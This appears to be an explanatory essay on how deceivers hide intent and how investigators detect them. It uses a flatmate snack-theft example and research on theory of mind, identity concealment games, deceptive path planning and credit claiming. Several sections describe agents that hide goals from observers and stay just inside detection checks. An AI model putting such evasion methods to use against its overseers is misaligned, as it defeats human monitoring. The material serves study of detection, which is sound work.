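The researchers also varied the share of red marbles in the box, which both players could see. Participants adjusted the size of their lies to what this share made plausible. They would have ignored it if they were just adding a little to the truth, or if they expected random challenges, in which case they would always have reported 10. In a second experiment, participants adjusted their lies to what the listener believed, even when they themselves believed something else. The second result is good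 evidence that liars model their audience, because a rule about one's own honesty can't easily explain it.

The evidence about listeners is weaker. Participants who judged reports took both plausibility and payoffs into account, but receivers can distrust a high number simply because it is rare and profitable, without considering what the sender believes about them. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* points to the same imbalance. It cites experiments in which children who lied better also did better on theory-of-mind tasks, and notes that people are generally poor at detecting deception. Planning a lie may be easier than detecting one because the liar has to model one audience with one set of beliefs, while an investigator has to model every suspect and what each suspect believes about the investigator.

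### Deception and scepticism at successive depths

Computer simulations can show what deeper reasoning would achieve if agents were capable of it. Many use interactive POMDPs, which extend the partially observable decision processes that robot teams use. In those processes, an agent tracks the probability of each hidden state of the world. In the interactive version, the hidden state includes the other agent's preferences and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent. The first agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the other acts. To keep the nesting finite, each agent models the other as reasoning one level less deeply than itself, down to an agent that models nobody.

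*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to simulate a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to one of two pieces of fruit and eats it, and each step lowers its payoff. The seller watches, guesses what the buyer likes, and sets prices for a second purchase. Each agent acts only to increase its own payoff, and the researchers did not instruct either one to deceive or distrust the other.

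Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. A buyer who doesn't think about the seller walks to the orange, because 9.5 − 9 is more than 0.5 − 1. The seller infers from the long walk that the buyer values the orange at more than about 9, and charges nearly that much for the next one.

A buyer who foresees this takes the apple. The buyer gives up 1 point now, but the seller then overestimates how much the buyer likes apples and lowers the price of the orange.

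A seller who reasons one level deeper expects the trick. A buyer using it takes a nearby apple whether or not they like apples, so the seller learns nothing from that choice. But if the buyer walks to a distant apple, the seller treats this as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, because walking that far would be too much effort for a bluff.

The buyer one level up models this sceptical seller, but in most layouts it still has to behave much like the previous buyer. It can manage only small tricks when the two pieces of fruit are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues infer that the benefit of deeper recursion levels off in games like this one. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its artificial deceivers to second-order theory of mind, citing earlier findings that deeper recursion helps little.

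Cara can apply the sceptical seller's reasoning without simulating anything. Ben would need no extra steps to leave crumbs by the bookcase, so if he might be sophisticated, Cara shouldn't treat them as strong evidence against Ana. Crumbs that Ben could have left only by making a very long detour would still be good evidence against Ana.

### Noticing a deceiver who reasons deeper

Scepticism helps an investigator against the kind of deceiver she has in mind. Her hypotheses leave out a deceiver who reasons more deeply than she does, just as Cara's once left out Ben's friend at the window, but here the investigator may be unable to imagine what is missing. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) propose in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that she can still notice that something is wrong.

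Their main example is a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender is either bargaining or making offers at random. The receiver can get better offers by rejecting a bargainer's low ones, but it gains nothing by rejecting a random sender's offers, so it accepts all of them.

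A deeper sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer. A bargainer would rarely do that, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so no run of low offers can change the receiver's mind.

The proposed defence adds two checks. The first uses a file-compression program to compare the offers with simulated sequences from each type of sender. A long run of identical low offers compresses much more than random offers usually do. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with what she should have earned from each type. If no type on her list passes both checks, she rejects every later offer, although this costs her money too.

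A sender that reasons more deeply can predict this response, so the threat restrains the sender even before the receiver carries it out. In one set of simulations, the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

The checks can narrow the gap without making the receiver better off, and some settings cut her earnings by more than half. Strict settings also raised false alarms against truly random senders, and the best settings differed between types of sender. The deceiver also knows how the checks work and can stay just inside their limits while imitating ordinary behaviour. Alon and colleagues tested this on simulated agents, so we don't yet know whether people detect deception in a similar way.

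Cara would need a long series of thefts to use this method, because one evening's crumbs are too little evidence. If crumbs have turned up beside the bookcase every week for three months, she may notice that no careless thief would be so regular, even if she can't work out who is planting them. She could then stop relying on crumbs and buy a lock.

### When such modelling is worth its cost

Deep modelling takes a lot of computing. Alon and colleagues estimate that an agent at depth k that considers M possible models of the other agent has to solve M^k decision problems. With three models, that is 9 problems at depth 2 and 81 at depth 4.

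Suspicion can also be wrong. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports simulations in which overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was tricking them, and lost rewards as a result. In the flat, if both flatmates are naive and Cara assumes that they are sophisticated, she loses most of the information in the crumbs and puts the probability that it was Ana at 0.55 when it should be 0.86.

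An investigator therefore has to decide how deep her reasoning should go before she starts calculating. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, argue that tests of theory of mind in language models usually leave this decision out, because the wording of the question reveals the depth required. When they asked GPT-4o which depth each question in two such tests required, it was almost always right. Teo and colleagues' second experiment has the same limitation, since half of the participants learned from the instructions that the culprit had tried to avoid incriminating evidence, a possibility that investigators outside the laboratory have to think of themselves.

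Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rule for when an AI system should make this effort. The system adds up three weighted quantities and starts modelling the other agent's mind if the total passes a threshold:

- how much the two agents' information differs
- how far the system is from being able to work out a solution without modelling the other agent
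- how unequal it believes the two agents' reasoning abilities to be

A second test decides whether to trust the result. It favours clear signals and an able reasoner, and counts against complicated conflicts.

The first two quantities make sense for Cara. The culprit knows something she doesn't, and if a camera had filmed the fridge, she wouldn't need to think about anybody's plans. The third is more doubtful, because two equally clever flatmates have just as much reason to model each other. Gurney also describes a difference in information as necessary, but the sum can pass the threshold without one. He acknowledges this and leaves the choice to later work, along with the weights and several of the equations. Nobody has tested the rule in simulations or with people, so for now it is mainly a list of considerations.

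A simpler approach is to ask whether the extra modelling could change what Cara does. In the crumb example, Ana is the more likely culprit whether the odds are 6 to 1 or 1.2 to 1, so Cara can skip the deeper calculation if she only wants to name the more likely flatmate. But if she wants to be 80 per cent sure before she asks Ana for a new snack, she needs odds of 4 to 1. The crumbs give her those odds only if she puts the chance of a sophisticated culprit below about 26 per cent.

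## Hiding among agents who behave normally

Ana can hide her intent by making her act look like a mistake. Unlike framing Ben, this casts suspicion on nobody else. Suppose all the snack boxes in the fridge look alike, and honest flatmates sometimes pick up the wrong one. Ana can then take Cara's box on purpose, in full view. Cara will know that Ana took it, but not whether it was an accident.

### The identity concealment game

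*Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) describes this situation as a game between two players. Player 1 wins by reaching one of several target states. It is either a hostile agent trying to win or an ordinary agent that sometimes wins by chance. Player 2, the investigator, tries to stop Player 1 from winning and to find out which kind of agent it is.

The reference point is an "average player", a policy that gives the probability of each action an ordinary agent might take in each state. Both sides know this policy. The hostile player must win with probability 1, and it looks for the winning strategy that most resembles the average player's. Without the requirement to win, it could copy the average player and nobody could tell them apart.

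The game measures exposure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A run is the full record of one game, and the divergence compares how probable each run is under the two policies:

D = sum over runs of P(run | hostile) × ln[P(run | hostile) / P(run | average)]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio that the investigator gets from one run, and D is the average of its logarithm when the player is hostile. D is 0 if both kinds of player are equally likely to produce any given run. D is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

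### How long detection takes

Suppose honest flatmates take the wrong box on 10 per cent of evenings and Ana takes it on 30 per cent. Each evening is a run, independent of the others. When Ana takes the wrong box, the odds that she is doing it deliberately triple, because 0.3/0.1 = 3. When she doesn't, Cara multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. The divergence is the average of the two logarithms:

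D = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154 nats

Logarithms add when odds multiply, so n evenings provide nD nats of evidence on average. Karabag and colleagues use Sanov's theorem to estimate the probability that an average player would produce n runs resembling the hostile player's, which is roughly exp(−nD). For Ana, this probability falls to 0.05 after about 20 evenings.

If Ana takes the wrong box on only 15 per cent of evenings, D is 0.012 and Cara needs about 245 evenings to detect her. Ana's excess over the honest rate is a quarter of what it was, but detection takes 12 times as long, because D grows roughly with the square of the excess when the excess is small.

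These figures are only a rule of thumb. If Cara accuses anyone who takes the wrong box on at least 5 of 20 evenings, she would wrongly accuse an honest flatmate about 4 per cent of the time and catch Ana only 76 per cent of the time. Her conclusion also depends on her prior. Twenty typical evenings multiply the odds by about 22, so if she started at odds of 1 to 100, the probability that Ana is doing it deliberately is still only 0.18.

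### Actions that ordinary agents never take

If Ana might do something that no honest flatmate ever does, such as picking the lock on Cara's drawer, seeing her do it once would be enough to tell her from an honest flatmate. Runs in which she does it have probability 0 under the average policy, so the ratio for those runs is infinite, and so is D.

D is infinite even if Ana would pick the lock only one evening in a million, though Cara would then probably never see it happen. An infinite divergence therefore means that Cara could become certain, but not that she soon will. D is also infinite only if honest flatmates never pick the lock. If they do so one evening in 1,000, perhaps to rescue a trapped phone, and Ana does so one evening in 100, a picked lock multiplies the odds by only 10. An investigator who has never seen an honest agent do something should hesitate to assume that honest agents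 never do it.

Avoiding an ordinary action has a smaller effect. A flatmate who never takes the wrong box has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, and stands out as too careful after about 28 evenings.

### The price of winning

The need to win limits how well a hostile player can hide. Suppose the investigator records only whether the player won each run. If average players win with probability w and the hostile player always wins, the divergence of this summary is ln(1/w). Summarising the runs can't increase the divergence, by the data processing inequality, which Karabag and colleagues use in their proofs. D must therefore be at least ln(1/w).

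If Ana insists on getting Cara's snack every evening, D is therefore at least ln(10), or 2.3 nats, however clumsy she pretends to be, and exp(−nD) falls to 0.01 or less after two evenings. A hostile agent can hide well only where ordinary agents often succeed by accident. If ordinary agents won half the time, for example, the minimum D would be 0.69 nats, and the investigator would need about five runs.

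The divergence of a run is the sum of the divergences at each step, so the hostile player can save its unusual behaviour for moments when it matters. Karabag and colleagues illustrate this with an evader who has to get six blocks away from a pursuer on a street grid. At each step, traffic blocks each intersection with probability 0.5. A pursuer at a blocked intersection has to wait. The average evader waits 80 per cent of the time and crosses illegally the other 20 per cent. At a clear intersection, it moves one block 80 per cent of the time and otherwise speeds, covering two blocks.

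The table compares this with the hostile evader's best policy. Applying the formula for D to the published probabilities gives the last column.

| Situation | Suspicious action | Average evader | Hostile evader | Divergence of the step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer two blocks away, both intersections clear | Speeding | 20% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Pursuer one block away, both clear | Speeding | 20% | 51% | 0.28 |
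| Pursuer one block away, both blocked | Crossing | 20% | 26% | 0.02 |
| Pursuer one block away, only the evader's blocked | Crossing | 20% | 100% | 1.64 |

The hostile evader behaves almost normally when the pursuer is stuck, and reveals itself only when waiting could lead to capture. An investigator who averages behaviour over all situations would obscure the most informative moments by mixing them with many uninformative ones.

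Karabag and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium if the hostile player can guarantee a win using only moves an average player sometimes makes. Both players can then base their choices on the current state alone. Stalling doesn't help the hostile player, because D is infinite whenever the game's expected length is.

In equilibrium, the investigator also steers the game towards states where a hostile player has to behave differently from an ordinary one. Cara can do the same by moving her snack to a shelf that people seldom reach by accident. This lowers w and raises the minimum exposure of anyone who still takes the snack.

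### Learning about the investigator

The hostile player can hide better against an investigator who plays imperfectly than it can in equilibrium, but it first has to learn how she plays. Experimenting would expose it, so Karabag and colleagues have it learn only from records of her games with average players. Their algorithm estimates the investigator's policy in states with enough examples and plans against that estimate. If play reaches a state with too few examples, the hostile player copies the average player from then on.

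They prove that, with enough records, this comes close to the best possible concealment while keeping the chance of losing low. But the number of records needed to guarantee this grows exponentially as the tolerated chance of losing shrinks. With an equilibrium exposure of 1 nat, a margin of 0.1 nats and a 10 per cent chance of losing, the formula requires more than 10^15 runs for 95 per cent confidence. This is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough in practice. The difficulty is that average players seldom visit some states that a hostile player needs to know about. In simulations with too few records, the learner hid well but often lost, in some cases more often than the average player.

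### Hiding and showing with the same objective

Related research covers agents that hide their goals. In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, Miura and Zilberstein define planning problems in which the agent's reward depends on what an observer believes. The agent needs a model of how the observer updates those beliefs, usually by Bayes' rule, and a score for each possible belief. The agent will show its goal if the score rises with the probability the observer gives to the true goal, and hide it if the score rises with the observer's uncertainty. An agent scored only on uncertainty could do well by doing nothing, so the score also has to reward progress on the task, much as the hostile player has to win as well as hide.

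In Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018), a single number decides between hiding and showing. The agent maximises

expected reward + β × information

where the information is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between how the agent acts when it has a particular goal and how it acts averaged over all its goals. The agent's own average behaviour takes the place of the average player's. A positive β makes the agent show its goal, and a negative β makes it hide it.

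Suppose Ana walks down the hall equally often to the kitchen and to the bathroom, and Cara can see which side Ana uses. By habit, Ana keeps left on 80 per cent of kitchen trips and 20 per cent of bathroom trips. She could also use both sides equally on every trip, or always keep left for the kitchen and right for the bathroom. Her habit is worth 10 to her, and each alternative is worth 9.5.

| Ana's way of walking | Reward | Information (nats) | Total with β = −5 | Total with β = 0 | Total with β = 5 |
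|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 10 | 0.19 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Both sides equally | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| A different side for each room | 9.5 | 0.69 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 13.0 |

Ana keeps her habit if β is 0, uses both sides equally if β is −5, and uses a different side for each room if β is 5. This method doesn't need a model of Cara. No observer can do better than guessing if the information is 0, but Strouse and colleagues point out that a particular observer may still fail to use the information when it is positive.

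*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) counts possible goals instead. An agent hides its goal by choosing a plan whose observable traces fit at least k possible goals, and shows it by choosing one whose traces fit at most j. The same search algorithm finds both kinds of plan. For example, a robot that might be building a chair or a table reveals little by starting with the legs and much more by starting with the chair's back. Counting goals ignores their probabilities, so an agent whose traces fit three goals has still hidden very little if one of them has a probability of 0.98.

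An agent may also want to hide from one observer and inform another. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) shows that one plan can do both if the observers have different sensors, although the agent may have to be less clear to its friends to confuse its adversaries.

### What hiding a destination costs

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, calculate how long a traveller can hide its destination from an observer who expects efficient routes. They distinguish simulation, which makes a false destination look more likely than the real one, from dissimulation, which only stops the real one from standing out. Close enough to the real destination, every route gives it away. With one decoy, the distance at which this happens is about

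(distance between the two destinations + distance from start to real one − distance from start to decoy) / 2

If both destinations are 10 units from the start and 6 units apart, the traveller can hide its destination until it is 3 units away.

Masters and Sardina compared strategies on 50 problems based on video game maps. The shortest routes had an average length of 215.9. Routes that went to a decoy first averaged 375.2, or 74 per cent more. The best dissimulating routes averaged 248.7, only 15 per cent more, and hid the destination for just as long. A tenth of the way to the point where hiding becomes impossible, even the shortest routes hid the destination in 78 per cent of the problems, because the early part of an efficient route often suits several destinations. A direct route is therefore weak evidence that the traveller isn't hiding anything.

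These results depend on a naive observer. Miura and Zilberstein warn that an observer who expects manipulation may draw the opposite conclusion. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies the harder case of an observer who learns over repeated encounters. The identity concealment game is less vulnerable to this problem because its equilibrium already assumes an investigator who responds as well as possible.

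Planning against a known observer can also take too much computation. Miura and Zilberstein prove that the general planning problem, where the observer is Bayesian, is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of checking whether an act is a cause. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) gives approximate methods with theoretical guarantees.

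### When nobody knows what is normal

Cara may not know that honest flatmates take the wrong box on 10 per cent of evenings. If Ana does it on 30 per cent and Ben on 10 per cent, Cara can see that they differ, but she can't tell which of them is unusual.

Li, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing*, study several sequences of observations, one of which comes from a different distribution. Their test compares each sequence with what the others have in common. With at least three sequences (here, one per suspect), it finds the one that differs even if nobody knows either distribution in advance, and its probability of error falls exponentially as the sequences get longer.

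If Cara does know the normal rate, Li and colleagues show that her error falls at the same exponential rate in the long run whether or not she knows Ana's. For rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the error falls at an exponential rate of 0.067 per evening, so as a rule of thumb she needs about 45 evenings to reach an error of 0.05. This is longer than the 20 evenings calculated earlier because Cara can now also go wrong when Ana has a good run while an honest flatmate has a bad one.

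But an agent who behaves unusually isn't necessarily hostile. Suppose Ben is absent-minded and takes the wrong box by mistake on 15 per cent of evenings. After 245 evenings, his record will look just as suspicious as that of a thief who takes it equally often. No single policy describes every honest agent, so with enough data, a test against the average will flag anyone who isn't average. Cara needs to know how much honest people differ as well as how they behave on average.

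### Seeing only part of what happens

In the identity concealment game, both players see every state and every past action, but Cara sees much less. If she notices only half of the wrong boxes, she observes a rate of 5 per cent for honest flatmates and 15 per cent for Ana. The divergence falls from 0.154 to 0.070 nats, so she needs about 43 evenings instead of 20.

Partial observation can also make hiding harder. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends Miura and Zilberstein's approach to observers who see only part of what happens, but assumes that the agent knows exactly which observations the observer receives. Without this knowledge, Ana might behave normally in the kitchen but give herself away in the hall because she doesn't know the observer can see her there.

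### More than one hider

Li and colleagues' results are weaker when several sequences are unusual. If the number of outliers is unknown and each may behave differently, they prove that no single test can guarantee an exponentially falling error in every case, even if the normal distribution is known, though some tests may still work well in particular cases. If Cara doesn't know what is normal and hiders outnumber honest agents, an honest agent can look like the outlier. For example, if two of the three suspects in a flat take the wrong box on 30 per cent of evenings, the honest flatmate looks like the odd one out.

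Several hiders can also split the thefts between them, which makes each one harder to detect. One thief with a rate of 30 per cent takes 20 more boxes per 100 evenings than an honest flatmate. Four thieves with rates of 15 per cent take the same number of extra boxes between them, but Cara would need about 245 evenings to detect any one of them alone. If she tests the four together and they act independently, their divergences add up to 0.049 nats per evening, and she needs only about 61 evenings.

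## Making one's role known

Some agents prefer that Cara find out the truth, because they want to clear themselves, be thanked or make her understand that an act was a reprisal. They all expect her to respond better if she is sure than if she is guessing.

A guilty flatmate also wants to look innocent, and a lazy one would enjoy the thanks. Cara should believe a message only to the extent that a flatmate is more likely to send it when it is true than when it is false, which is the likelihood ratio again. Agents can send such a message by acting in a way that is easy to interpret, offering proof, or just saying so.

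### Movements that are easy to read

Roboticists have studied readable actions because people who work beside a robot need to know what it is about to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, usually the shortest path. Legible motion lets an observer work out the goal early. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two adjacent objects. A straight reach leaves the target ambiguous, and curving early makes it clearer but is less efficient.

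*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) restates the formula for what the observer infers, with path length as the cost:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−length so far − shortest way on to goal) / exp(−shortest whole route to goal) × P(goal)

The fraction depends only on how much longer than necessary the walk would be if it ended at that goal. The legibility score then averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, which lasts for a time T:

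legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

The weight T − t favours early clues, so the first half of the movement counts for three-quarters of the score.

Suppose Ben is carrying a mouldy snack to the bin while Cara watches from the sofa. The far wall is 4 metres in front of him, with the bin 1 metre to the right of the point opposite him and his bedroom door 1 metre to the left. Cara initially thinks he is equally likely to be going to either. Suppose he walks straight towards the bin. Halfway there, he is still on the shortest route to the bin, but going to the door from that point would make his whole walk 0.44 metres longer than the shortest route to the door. The odds that he is heading for the bin are then exp(0.44), or 1.55 to 1, a probability of 0.61.

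If Ben first swings out to a point 2 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right, he adds 0.44 metres to a walk to the bin, or 1.58 metres to a walk to the door. The probability that he is heading for the bin is then 0.76. Swinging out 3 metres would raise it to 0.84 but add 2.3 metres to his walk.

Exaggerating a movement helps real observers only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a robot could stray from the expected path. Untrained people read the robot's intent better within the limit, but beyond it they found the movement confusing and became less confident. A likely reason is that the formula includes only the goals on its list, whereas someone who sees Ben veer towards a far corner may wonder whether he is going somewhere else entirely.

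Dragan and colleagues' experiments also supported the prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict. In Dragan (2015), *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, predictable and legible motion improved people's trust, comfort and performance on a physical task they shared with a robot. The thesis also extends the method to deception, using the same observer. For example, Ana could swing towards the bin, wait for Cara to look away, and take the snack to her room. Legible motion is therefore most useful between agents who have no reason to mislead each other.

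### Showing what one knows

Actions can also demonstrate facts about the world. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) models such demonstrations in steps, much as Teo and colleagues model thieves, except that the actor wants the observer to reach the right answer.

1. An ordinary actor just tries to do the task.
2. A literal observer assumes she is watching an ordinary actor, so P(facts | actions) ∝ P(actions | facts, ordinary goals) × P(facts).
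3. A demonstrator chooses actions both for their effect on the task and for their effect on the literal observer's beliefs.
4. A pragmatic observer expects this, so P(facts | actions) ∝ P(actions | facts, ordinary goals, wish to inform) × P(facts).

In the first experiment, 58 participants moved a circle across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and participants knew which were safe. Half of them also learned that a partner would watch their moves, without seeing the points, and then play on a new grid. Participants without a partner took efficient routes, while those with one visited more coloured tiles and more different colours, which gave the partner more to learn from.

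Other participants then watched these routes and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high for routes made to inform a partner. Telling the observers that the actor was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14.

A second experiment used green tiles that could carry the player over the next tile. Strong ones worked three-quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time, and landing on a red tile lost the player 10 points. Participants who had to show a partner which kind of green tile they were using jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked a red tile. Trying to jump over a red tile loses an average of 2.5 points from a strong green tile and 7.5 from a weak one, so trying it suggests the player knows the tile is strong. This works only if the partner thinks about what the player knows. Ho and colleagues modeled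 a demonstrator who expects partners to learn only from where the player lands. The model predicted the increase in jumping, but not the increase in risky jumps.

These demonstrations more than doubled the odds that a new group of observers would identify the tile correctly, but telling that group about the actor's intention made no difference. Across both experiments, what the actor did mattered more than whether the observer knew the actions were for her benefit.

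The demonstrators earned more when their partners were right, so they had no reason to lie. The risky jump would give only limited protection against someone who did have a reason. A bluff with a weak tile costs 5 points more than an honest demonstration with a strong one, but the partner's answer was worth 50 points. A deceiver who gained that much from a wrong answer would still bluff. A costly action is good evidence only if the extra cost of faking it exceeds what the faker would gain.

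### Proof, and what silence means

Proof is the extreme case, because nobody can prove a false claim. If Ana shows Cara a video of herself at the gym all evening, Cara can rule her out. Because proof is possible, Cara also has a reason to notice who doesn't offer any.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. It is known as unravelling because one type of seller after another becomes unable to hide its quality by staying silent. *Universal modesty in signal-burying games* (Quillien, 2019) describes a version from biology, in which small toads croak even though croaking reveals their size.

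Suppose toads come in sizes 1 to 4, all equally common, and a rival assumes a silent toad is of average size, 2.5. Toads of sizes 3 and 4 then do better by croaking. Once they do, the average size of silent toads is 1.5, so toads of size 2 also croak. That leaves only toads of size 1, and a rival who understands this can tell their size whether they croak or not.

With suspects, the argument has only one step. If every innocent flatmate can prove their innocence without giving anything up, they all will. Cara could then identify the culprit by their silence and wouldn't need to examine the crumbs.

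But innocent people often have no proof, as when Ana has spent the evening asleep. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure need not unravel if the audience can't tell whether someone is withholding information or never had any. If a share q of innocent suspects have an alibi and always show it, and no culprit can produce one, a suspect's silence multiplies the odds of guilt by 1/(1 − q).

| Innocent suspects with an alibi | Silence multiplies the odds of guilt by | Probability of guilt, from 0.50 | Probability of guilt, from 0.10 |
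|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 | 1 |

At 80 per cent, silence raises the probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.83. If Cara started with ten equally likely suspects, one who stays silent is still probably innocent.

These figures apply when Cara questions only one suspect. If she knows that either Ana or Ben did it, and each would be equally likely to have an alibi if innocent, then silence from both returns the probability that Ana did it to 0.50. If Ben produces an alibi, Ana must be the culprit, whatever she says. Cara should therefore hear from everyone before she infers much from one person's silence.

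Innocent people may also stay silent because their alibi is embarrassing. If a quarter of those with an alibi keep it private, only 60 per cent of innocent suspects speak up, and silence raises the probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.71. If instead one culprit in ten can fake an alibi, showing one lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.11 rather than to 0.

A culprit who plans ahead can exploit this by choosing when to act. Most innocent flatmates can say whom they were with at seven in the evening, but hardly any can at three in the morning, so a culprit who acts then and stays silent doesn't stand out.

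### Claims of responsibility

Anyone can claim responsibility without proof, so the value of such a claim depends on who would want to make it. Most terrorist attacks go unclaimed, even though a common theory treats terrorism as a way of sending a message, which seems to require that the audience know the sender. According to American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014), groups claimed 61 per cent of attacks in the 1970s, 14.5 per cent from the late 1990s through 2004, and 12.4 per cent from 1998 to 2011. Most of the fall came before the last two periods, which overlap.

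Kearns, Conlon and Young (2014), in *Lying About Terrorism*, argue that groups can have strategic reasons both for staying silent and for making false statements. They distinguish four lies:

| Lie | Did the group carry out the attack? | What the group says |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | No | It did it |
| False flag | Yes | A rival did it |
| Hot potato | No | A rival did it |
| Omission | Yes | Nothing |

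A group may falsely claim an attack because its enemies doubt that it can carry out its threats, or to stop another group from demonstrating its power. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that false-flag attacks are hard to identify, since a successful one looks like someone else's work. So nobody can say with confidence how common they are.

Silence has a more obvious benefit, since it may spare the group retaliation. Abrahms and Conrad (2016), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, report that leaders of terrorist groups generally deny that their own operatives carried out an attack. *Time is of the Essence* offers a different explanation, in which the value of a claim changes as a group ages.

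Kearns (2021), in *When to Take Credit for Terrorism?*, studied attacks in 160 countries between 1998 and 2016 and separated claims from attributions by others. Others attributed about half of the unclaimed attacks to a specific group. More deaths generally made both claims and attributions more common, but when the targets were civilians, a high death toll made claims more common and attributions rarer. Shame about killing civilians therefore can't be the whole explanation for silence. Even large attacks that happen days apart can differ in whether anyone claims them. The National Interest's *Why Terrorists Do—and Don't—Take Credit for Attacks* notes that nobody claimed the Ataturk Airport bombing of June 2016, which killed 45 people, but ISIS claimed a bombing in Baghdad five days later that killed over 200.

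Estimates vary on how often anyone identifies the group responsible for an attack. According to Maryland Today, only about a third of attacks since 1990 have been attributed to a specific group. This is hard to reconcile with Kearns's figure, but the two may cover different years or define attribution differently.

An investigator can treat a claim of responsibility like any other clue. Suppose a group claims 15 per cent of its own attacks and 1 per cent of attacks by others, which gives a claim a likelihood ratio of 15. If the investigator initially suspected ten groups equally, a claim by this group raises the probability that it was responsible from 0.10 to 0.63. If the group instead claims 5 per cent of other groups' attacks, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to 0.25.

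The group's silence has a ratio of 0.85/0.99, or 0.86, so it is almost no evidence. Unravelling fails here because groups that did carry out an attack usually stay silent too.

### When states admit to hacking

States also vary in how openly they take credit. In the War on the Rocks article *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, Poznansky and Perkoski (2016) compare three cases. China denied any part in the theft of personal data on millions of US federal employees. Current and former US officials anonymously acknowledged responsibility for Stuxnet, the software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, put its logo on the websites it attacked.

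Poznansky and Perkoski argue that the attribution problem disappears when attackers claim credit. This claim is too strong if groups can lie about cyber attacks as they do about bombings. A rival could copy a group's logo, so the logo shows only whom the attacker wants people to blame.

Their later study, *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2018), attributes the choice to the attacker's aims and to whether the attacker is a state. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski explains that an attacker who wants attention for a cause has to be known, while one who wants to change the course of events may do better by staying hidden. He gives the example of Russia, which would have gained little by claiming credit for its alleged interference in the 2016 US election, since doubt about who was responsible made it harder for the United States to respond firmly.

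A state that uses coercion must let its target know who is making the demand, but it doesn't have to tell the public. Perkoski describes North Korea's attack on Sony as blackmail of this kind, in which the attacker needed only to convince the company that it had the stolen material. The material can also serve as proof of the attacker's role, since someone who hadn't broken in would find it hard to produce. An attacker can therefore use a private message to convince its target while leaving everyone else unsure who was responsible.

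This explanation rests on a small number of known cases. Perkoski notes that historians may have to wait 30 or 40 years for the classified documents they need to learn what states were doing. Operations that states kept secret are missing from the evidence, which probably makes acknowledgement look more common than it is.

### Good deeds done in secret

A bomber may have obvious reasons to avoid credit, but some people also hide acts that would earn them praise. Donors in the United States made 17 anonymous gifts of more than $10 million in 2017. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) explain such behaviour with what they call the signal-burying game.

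A sender wants a receiver to accept them as a partner. Senders are of high, medium or low quality, and only they know which. Strong receivers gain only from high senders, while weak receivers gain from high or medium ones. A sender can do nothing, give up some payoff to send a clear signal that everyone sees, or give up the same amount to send a buried signal. Receivers discover a buried signal only some of the time, but when they do, they also learn that the sender tried to hide it. Low senders can't give up enough to send either signal.

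The interesting equilibrium is one in which high senders bury their signals, medium senders send clear ones, and low senders send none. Strong receivers then accept only buried signals, and weak receivers accept both kinds. Let r be the chance that a buried signal comes to light, S and W the shares of strong and weak receivers, s and w what the sender gains from partnering with each, and c the cost of signalling. These quantities can differ between high and medium senders, apart from S and W. Four conditions must hold:

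1. High senders prefer to bury: r(S × s + W × w) ≥ W × w
2. Medium senders prefer not to: r(S × s + W × w) ≤ W × w
3. Burying is worth the cost for high senders: r(S × s + W × w) ≥ c
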